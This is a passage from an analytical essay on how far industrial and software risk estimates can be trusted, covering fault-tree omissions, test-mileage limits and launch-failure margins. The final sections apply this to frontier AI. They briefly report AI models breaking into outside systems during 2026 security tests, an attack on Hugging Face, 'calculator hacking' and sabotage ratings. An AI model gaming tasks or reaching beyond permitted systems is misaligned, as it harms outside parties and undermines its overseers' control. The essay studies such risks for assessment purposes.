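The disagreement over the truck's loading arm is the most informative. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves unintentionally, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges wrongly. It found failure data only for the first and had to guess the rest. Those guesses made up most of its estimate of about one accident per 480 years. The next highest estimate was about 350 times lower, and the lowest was one per 6.7 million years.

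The plant expected ten truck deliveries a year, so the lowest estimate implies one accident in about 67 million deliveries. That seems too rare, given that drivers can move off too early and workers can make bad connections. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic, and the team that produced it may have guessed badly, but the other teams may have reported such low figures because their failure data didn't cover these mistakes. The exercise included no accident record that could settle the question.

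The teams also disagreed about what would happen after an accident. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed all its contents would escape into the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would contain the liquid, and one that part of the roof would fail. For an ammonia spill from a ship onto water in calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the ammonia could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers.

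Some of the final results were closer than these differences suggest. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed one in a million, and its average radius ranged from 820 to 1,676 meters. Estimates for large accidents still varied widely, from 20 to 2,000 people affected in an accident expected once per 100,000 years, assuming a deliberately exaggerated population around the plant.

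Six of the seven teams broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh counted how many separate things had to go wrong before each accident, without estimating how likely each of those things was. It ranked a ruptured truck tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six ranked it least likely.

*Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools on an imaginary plant, found closer agreement, with results largely within one order of magnitude. It credits the improvement partly to standard Dutch manuals. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, distinguishes reliability (consistent measurements) from validity (measuring what one set out to measure). A standard manual can make estimates more reliable without making them more valid. In the ammonia exercise, four of the six teams gave a pressurized tank the same failure rate, one per two million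 years. This matches the default figure that excludes corrosion and operating errors, so if that figure is too low, the four teams agreed because they made the same mistake.

### The missing branches

Reviewers are supposed to catch such omissions, but people are bad at noticing what isn't on a diagram. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six specific branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups saw trees with three of the six removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree.

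If people had noticed the gaps, they would have moved the missing share into "all other problems".

| Group | Share given to "other" with the full tree | Share it should have had with branches missing | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

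The students moved only 16% of the missing share in one version and 28% in the other. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew the subject better were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

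In a second study, people who saw an incomplete fault tree also gave lower overall estimates of how often cars fail to start. This error matters most for a risk estimate because missing branches lower the estimated total, as well as distorting the share of failures attributed to each cause.

The experiment's "correct" shares came from other people's judgments of the full tree, not from breakdown records, and the groups that saw incomplete trees had only 16 to 29 members. The effect is fairly small by the standards of risk assessment, since leaving out 39% of failures makes an estimate too low by a factor of about 1.6. The study helps explain why reviewers miss an omission, but the size of the resulting error depends on what was omitted.

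Experts are also too sure of their numbers. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128. Overconfidence does not by itself make estimates too high or too low, but it makes errors harder to recognize because the stated range looks narrow enough to rely on.

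### Research on risk analysis itself

In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed what researchers mean by a valid risk analysis, how they propose to check one, and what evidence supports the claims people make for the method. They note that there is far too little research on validity, given how widely industry uses these analyses.

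Rae and colleagues reject the claim that the total risk figure is accurate enough to decide whether a system meets a target, mainly because teams' estimates differ so much. They find no controlled evidence that calculating numbers improves safety more than a similar analysis without them. They accept that the exercise is probably useful in some way, for example by making engineers look closely at the design, but they consider this a poor defense of such an expensive method.

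Rae and colleagues sort flawed risk assessments into four levels to help reviewers find faults. At the lowest level, nobody can reconstruct how the analysts got their result. At the second, errors such as ignoring software or human mistakes dominate the result. At the third, errors distort the result but don't dominate it. At the highest, competent experts can still reasonably disagree about the data or the science. They checked their list of flaws against nine published reviews of risk assessments, and all but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review.

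The paper puts false independence at the third level, where errors are unlikely to dominate. That placement looks wrong, because the paper's own example with the twelve bolts shows that false independence can make a result meaningless.

The nine reviews are a small sample, on subjects from food safety to radioactive waste. Two of them, on the Reactor Safety Study and on the Shuttle after Challenger, said that some of the results they examined looked contrived. Six criticized assessments for not planning later checks of their estimates and assumptions against evidence. If that omission is typical, it is one reason so few predictions can be scored now.

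Taylor tracked 92 plants after their risk analyses to compare actual accidents with predictions. The overall methodology stayed much the same, but the accident models and failure frequencies it used changed over time, so an average over all 92 plants would mix results from several versions of the method.

Human-error predictions from the 1990s were harder to check, because only a few plants had usable records. The necessary data hadn't existed when analysts calculated the original accident frequencies, so the comparison with later accidents used newer data in the old calculations. The results gave some support to the numerical side of the method, but they couldn't test the original frequencies. Such a comparison can show that the calculations work with good data, but not that someone in the 1990s could have predicted the accidents.

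Relative risk may be easier to predict. Williams (1992) describes a study that predicted that one of two technically similar hazardous sites had about twice the major-accident risk of the other because of how it managed safety. The companies then supplied accident data suggesting that one site's occupational safety performance was about twice as good. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of sites, and everyday workplace injuries often have different causes from explosions and toxic releases.

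Miller argues that comparisons of risk estimates are no more trustworthy than the absolute figures, since the two estimates may rest on different wrong assumptions. But if both are ten times too high for the same reason, their order is still right. Comparing one team's estimates for two similar designs is therefore probably more reliable than comparing estimates from different teams.

### How selection distorts the record

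Many well-known comparisons of risk estimates with incident records exist only because something went wrong. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, an article in an oil industry magazine, cites major fires in the rail tunnel between Britain and France in 1996, 2006, 2008, 2012 and 2015, although the tunnel's risk assessment should show that a fire is extremely unlikely. Five fires in twenty years are strong evidence against such an assessment. But the tunnel is a useful example because of its fires, and an article about failed predictions is unlikely to mention tunnels without fires.

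This selection inflates the error factor even when every estimate is right. In the earlier example of a hundred accurate estimates that each imply 0.1 accidents, the nine or ten systems that have had an accident will have an average error factor of about 10.5, compared with about 1 across all hundred.

The systems without accidents do little to correct this impression. For each of these 90 or so systems, the lack of accidents rules out, at 95% confidence, only estimates more than about 30 times too low, so it is consistent with both an accurate estimate and one that is twenty times too low. Pooling all hundred records, with about ten accidents expected in total, would give a much better answer, but only if somebody had collected the estimates before knowing which systems would fail.

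Selection can't explain the worst cases. If Boeing's prediction for the 787 battery had been right, the chance of two ventings so early would have been about one in 74,000. We would expect to find such a coincidence only among tens of thousands of similar predictions that were accurate and equally early in their records. The Shuttle management's estimate would need an even less likely coincidence. Both estimates were badly wrong, but their error factors are poor evidence of how far estimates typically miss.

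### Is there an average error?

A few sets of estimates give a fairer picture because researchers compared a whole group of systems instead of choosing one after an accident. The figures here come from cases discussed earlier.

| Set | Estimates | Too low | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency coolant injection at US nuclear plants | 11 | 9 | Total failures about 1.3 times the prediction |
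| Army radios | 9 | 6 | Median error factor 3.2 |
| Commercial electronics and aircraft parts | 14 | 2 | Most were 2 to 12 times too high |
| Misbehavior of GPT-5.4 | 20 | 12 | Median error a factor of about 1.5, in either direction |

Only slightly more than half of the estimates in these sets (29 of 54) were too low. Most of the errors were smaller than a factor of ten, but a few of the radios and some systems in the Army's wider survey did far worse than predicted.

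The sets aren't random samples and cover very different things, so the total of 29 isn't a general rate. The nuclear plants, for example, seem to have been mostly ones whose estimates already matched the record. But the sets are evidence against the idea that risk estimates are nearly always too low by orders of magnitude. For failures common enough to count, the typical error is probably a factor of a few, and its direction depends on the field and on who made the estimate.

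All four sets concern frequent events, so their average can't be applied to an estimate of one catastrophe per million years. An omitted cause that changes a common failure rate by 1% could account for most of a rate that low. The mechanisms therefore give good reason to expect very low estimates to be too low more often than too high, but no data show how often or by how much.

Even with such data, the average error could be misleading. If 99 estimates were exactly right and the hundredth was too low by a factor of 10,000, the average error factor would be about 101 and the median would be 1. A regulator who relied on the median would be unprepared for the one bad estimate, but multiplying every estimate by 101 would make the other 99 far too high.

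## Can testing or a correction make a low estimate trustworthy?

Nobody knows how far very low estimates typically miss, so a regulator can't correct them all with one standard factor. The remaining options are for a developer to test the finished system long enough to confirm the estimate, or for someone to adjust the estimate for the chance that it is wrong. Testing can confirm moderate failure rates but not the lowest ones. Adjustments can be applied even to the lowest rates, but they need inputs that are often hard to measure.

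### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

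The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. So 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. The same rule holds for hours or miles if failures occur at a steady rate. To show that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of testing without a failure.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not by itself mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test.

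Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per hour, or one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate this, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli analyzed a target ten times stricter, a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

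A target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable for a critical aircraft system, but it is impossible to demonstrate by testing before the aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

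#### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, so they could try to extrapolate the improvement instead of waiting to observe it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

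Using two programs doesn't avoid the problem either. If each fails once in 30,000 demands and they fail independently, both fail together only once in 900 million, and showing each program's rate would take only about 90,000 trials without a failure. But experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written programs improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for the other's. Measuring directly how often both fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

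A mathematical proof does not replace testing, because a proof can contain mistakes and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Faster testing helps if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing. A system with one input per day would need 1.3 years if each trial takes a tenth of a second. Developers can therefore test an emergency shutdown system much more convincingly than a flight control system that acts all the time.

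By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for more systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their retrospective from that year, Littlewood and Strigini note that the main doubt then becomes whether the test setup is trustworthy and can tell a failure from a success. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, for example, was off mainly because the deployment simulation wasn't realistic enough, which more replays would not have fixed.

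#### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the research organization RAND, calculated how many miles it would take to show that a driverless car is safe. The calculation started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
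| Measure a death rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Testing for injuries takes far fewer miles than testing for deaths. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock still concluded that test driving alone could not establish cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale, because real cars would have some failures and would then need much longer tests.

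Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 271 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, after the decision to deploy, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock. The miles also cover many software versions and include about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so they are not a clean test of a single system. They are still very good evidence about injuries, which take far fewer miles to assess.

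### Starting from a modest belief

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that because driving enough test miles is impractical, a manufacturer needs some other basis for confidence before mass deployment. That confidence might come from simulations or from a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly.

Bayesian inference combines such a belief with test results. Its usual form requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and almost nobody can justify that much detail. When a test produces no failures, the answer can depend largely on the invented details.

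Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many sets of detailed probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to RAND's problem. Their hypothetical manufacturer aims for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, but only has to support the much weaker claim that its car is at least as safe as a human driver.

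If the test produces no deaths, the worst case has only two possibilities. The 90% belief sits exactly at the goal, which is the worst rate that still meets it. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, where a car that fails the claim has the best chance of passing the test. With $\theta$ for the initial belief, $\epsilon$ for the goal, $p$ for the human rate and $n$ for the miles driven, the final confidence is approximately

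$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

A car with the goal fatality rate would have about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car with the human rate would have about a 47% chance.

- Weight on the good car: 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.893
- Weight on the bad car: 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047
- Confidence in the claim: 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047) = 95%

The manufacturer therefore needs only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If its initial belief were 10% instead of 90%, it would need 476 million. A conservative assessor who started at 50% would require about 273 million, which is roughly RAND's figure.

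The test is shorter almost entirely because the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The 69 million miles only reduced the doubt from 10% to 5%. An assessor who can't defend that initial confidence can't justify the shorter test. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stronger than the design goal, because the assessor never expressed a belief about anything better.

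A single death during testing raises the required mileage about twentyfold. For a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion. In the new worst case, the 90% belief refers to a nearly perfect car that kills someone once in $10^{15}$ miles, so a death is far more likely to have come from a bad car. But that rate is an assumption about the best performance possible. If the best possible car had one death per 100 billion miles, the requirement would fall to about 1.6 billion, still more than eight times the figure for a test without a death.

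An estimate can also be conservative for one question but not for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, is not the worst case for another, such as the average expected rate. An assessor who reuses the first worst case for the second measure will get an answer that is too optimistic.

Poor records can cause a similar error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. The monitor can miss a danger or step in needlessly. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not which error it made, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

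### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its operating conditions stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer has driven version A for 69 million miles without a death and now wants to make the same claim about version B. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far B must also drive without a death, depending on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

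| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 1% doubt about the update, version B needs more than a quarter as much driving as the original test. With 20% doubt, it needs far more driving than version A did, even though the assessor has more evidence than before. This happens because the assessor started with a 90% belief that A met its goal, but has no separate belief about B, only a comparison with A. If engineers can make an independent case for B, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

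A better record for A can even make B harder to approve. After a huge number of clean miles, A might be exceptionally safe, and B could then be worse than A and also fail the claim. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a move to a new city, where the doubt is about the roads instead of the software.

Even a small repair can cause this problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seemed to be another long run without failures. The difficulty is greater for frontier AI models, because a successor is usually more than a small repair. Anthropic issued a new sabotage rating about every two months in 2026. If each model needs its own clean record, few will be in use long enough to get one.

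Staged deployment is a partial answer. Salako and Muhammad describe work in which an operator first releases a few vehicles, uses their safe operation to justify a slightly larger fleet, and repeats the process. This limits the damage while confidence is low. The method suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as minor crashes, but not catastrophes that must never happen.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

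If no feasible test can confirm an estimate of one in a billion, someone relying on it has to trust the argument behind it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that more evidence can raise confidence in a claim about reliability but will rarely remove all doubt. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to include that doubt in the estimate. Let $X$ be the accident and $A$ the event that the argument is sound:

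$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

An analyst normally reports only $P(X|A)$, the risk if the argument is right. Suppose this is $10^{-9}$, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000:

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The overall risk is a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw in the argument. Refining the original calculation until it gave $10^{-12}$ would make practically no difference. The useful responses are to check the argument more thoroughly or to add protection that still works if the argument is wrong, such as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks.

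The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the reported risk were 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed would raise it only to about 1.1 in 100, even if a flaw made the accident certain.

#### Are the inputs just guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows either input. Littlewood and Strigini raised it in 1993 about mathematical proofs of software. They accepted that an analyst could in principle assign a probability that a proof was wrong, but thought the number would be hard to choose. Even an analyst who knew that a proof was wrong would learn nothing from this about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low.

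The result is certainly sensitive to the guesses. For a reported risk of one in a billion, the formula gives these totals:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 990 million |

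The totals differ by a factor of almost a million, so the formula can't establish that the true risk is one in a million. Someone could make any technology look dangerous by choosing suitable inputs.

But leaving out the second term is also a guess, and usually a worse one, because it assumes that the argument can't be wrong or that an error wouldn't matter. The formula is more useful for showing what a low estimate requires. If a flaw in the argument would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, a one in a million chance of such a flaw is enough to double the reported risk of one in a billion. An analyst who stands by the original figure therefore has to claim that fewer than one in a million arguments of this kind are unsound, which few people would claim about their own work.

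Researchers could also measure how often safety arguments for AI fail. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting similar figures for software, on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. Anthropic retroactively raised one of its four February 2026 ratings because it had overlooked the contractor platforms in its argument. Four ratings are far too few to establish a general rate, but one flawed argument among them suggests that an assumed flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low.

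### A margin for unknown risks

Two corrections from spaceflight rely less on guesswork because they use the records of earlier vehicles. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to cover causes that the analysts don't know about or have underestimated. The margin is a multiple of the known risk, and its size depends on how people develop the system.

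| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Total, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle and older rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | 3 | Intermediate cases, such as new technology under time pressure but with safety first | Atlas and a hypothetical safety-first Shuttle |
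| About 4 | 5 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind schedule, technology far beyond past experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

Suppose a new rocket is allowed to fail at most once in 200 flights, and its PRA gives a risk of 1 in 500. That estimate alone is well within the limit. But if the rocket belongs in the row with a margin of 4, its total risk is five times the estimate, or 1 in 100, which exceeds the limit. To pass, its PRA would have to give 1 in 1,000 or less.

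The rule discourages rushed development, which is an advantage over a flat safety factor. But the categories come from a handful of rockets, and the figures are less exact than they look in the table. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta's early risk was about equal to its known risk, which implies a margin of zero, yet they assigned its category a margin of about 1, perhaps to be cautious. For military equipment and other non-space systems, they started from the drop in failure rate between early and mature versions and assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of two.

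The margin is also far too small for the worst cases. Multiplying Boeing's predicted rate of 787 battery venting by ten would still have left it almost 40 times too low. Multiplying NASA management's Shuttle estimate by five would have given 1 in 20,000 per flight, but NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The margin corrects a competent assessment for what its authors couldn't easily have known, and neither estimate was competent in that sense.

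For very rare events, multiplying the known risk is probably the wrong kind of correction. The largest margin raises an estimate of $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$, while the example with a flawed argument gave $10^{-6}$. Benjamin and colleagues defend using a multiple because measures against known risks often reduce unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also protected it against damage from meteoroids and debris. They accept that this works only if the measures are broad. An extra backup pump might cut the known risk by a factor of a thousand without affecting an error in the software. The margin would then shrink by the same factor, even though the unknown risk hadn't changed.

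### What similar rockets did

US launch regulation relies more directly on past failures. A company that wants to launch a rocket must estimate how likely the rocket is to fail, because the wreckage could hurt people on the ground. Until March 2026, the federal rule *14 C.F.R. § 417.224* required the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights to account for all previous launches of vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances", so a company couldn't rely on a fault tree alone. Once a rocket had flown twice, the estimate had to account for its own results. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance on the replacement rule, also treats vehicles with fewer than two flights separately.

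In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) estimated how often new rockets fail from the first two flights of new US rockets since 1980. They included only developers with at least five earlier successes. Fifteen of 151 launches failed, or about 1 in 10. They explain that probabilistic risk assessments usually give much lower figures because they model a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early defects.

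Cross and Vesely then adjust the figure to the design. For an imaginary two-stage rocket, they combine the early failure rates of engines, separation systems, electronics and other parts, and get about 1 in 7.5 for the first flight. If some parts have already flown on other rockets, those parts get credit for that experience, and the figure falls to about 1 in 11. They combine the early failure rate $p_\epsilon$ with the PRA's mature rate $p_0$ like this:

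$$p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,p_\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a completely unproven design and 0 for a mature one. If the PRA gives 1 in 500, the early rate is 1 in 10 and $f$ is one half, the result is about 1 in 20. The equation has the same form as the one for a flawed argument, with $f$ in place of the chance of a flaw. The main advantage is that $p_\epsilon$ comes from real launches. Analysts still have to judge $f$, and Cross and Vesely caution that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket did.

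The estimate also depends heavily on which vehicles are treated as comparable. Cross and Vesely based their 10% figure only on launches since 1980, counted modified versions of old rockets as new, and left out inexperienced developers. Some earlier rockets did much worse. Benjamin and colleagues found that Thor failed in half of its first-year launches. An experienced company modifying an old design could reasonably use the 10% figure, but a newcomer with an untried design should probably expect a higher one.

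### Does AI have a comparison class?

Littlewood and Strigini write that past products can be a poor guide to a new one, because the sample may be too small or the new product may not belong to the same group. They found no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and asked whether an automatic landing system should count as similar to a computerized flight control system. It is just as hard to say whether a new AI model with more autonomy and better hacking skills is similar to the last one.

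The previous model's rate of everyday misbehavior is still a good guide to the next model's. GPT-5.2's measured rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as OpenAI's simulation did. The developer has many events to count, and successive chat models do similar work for similar users.

Something like the launch rule is more promising for serious incidents short of a catastrophe. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026. A developer that expects its next model to behave safely in similar tests could reasonably be required to start from those failures and explain what has changed. It might point to better monitoring or a properly isolated network, much as a rocket company gets credit for an engine that has already flown.

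Such a rule would need a shared list of incidents and a count of models and test runs, so that developers could calculate a rate. Current reporting laws probably wouldn't produce a complete list, since Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the attack on Hugging Face. The class would also change faster than a class of rockets does. Engineers make a rocket safer by repairing a fairly stable design, whereas a new AI model may behave better than its predecessor and still be able to do more damage.

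AI catastrophes have no suitable comparison class. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone with no prior belief who has seen $n$ successes in $n$ attempts: the chance of another success is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 model releases without a catastrophe, the formula would give the next release a 1 in 22 chance of causing one. That figure reflects the lack of data much more than any real danger. A sensible assessor would reach a lower figure, but would need evidence other than the release record to do so.

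There is a case for borrowing a correction from other industries, but it is weak. Frontier AI development arguably fits the conditions for Benjamin and colleagues' larger margins, because the technology is new and developers face competitive pressure. But those margins come mostly from machines that fail by exploding or crashing, and it isn't clear why a factor of five or ten should apply to a model that might mislead its developer. Anthropic's ratings are also verbal, so there is no number to multiply.
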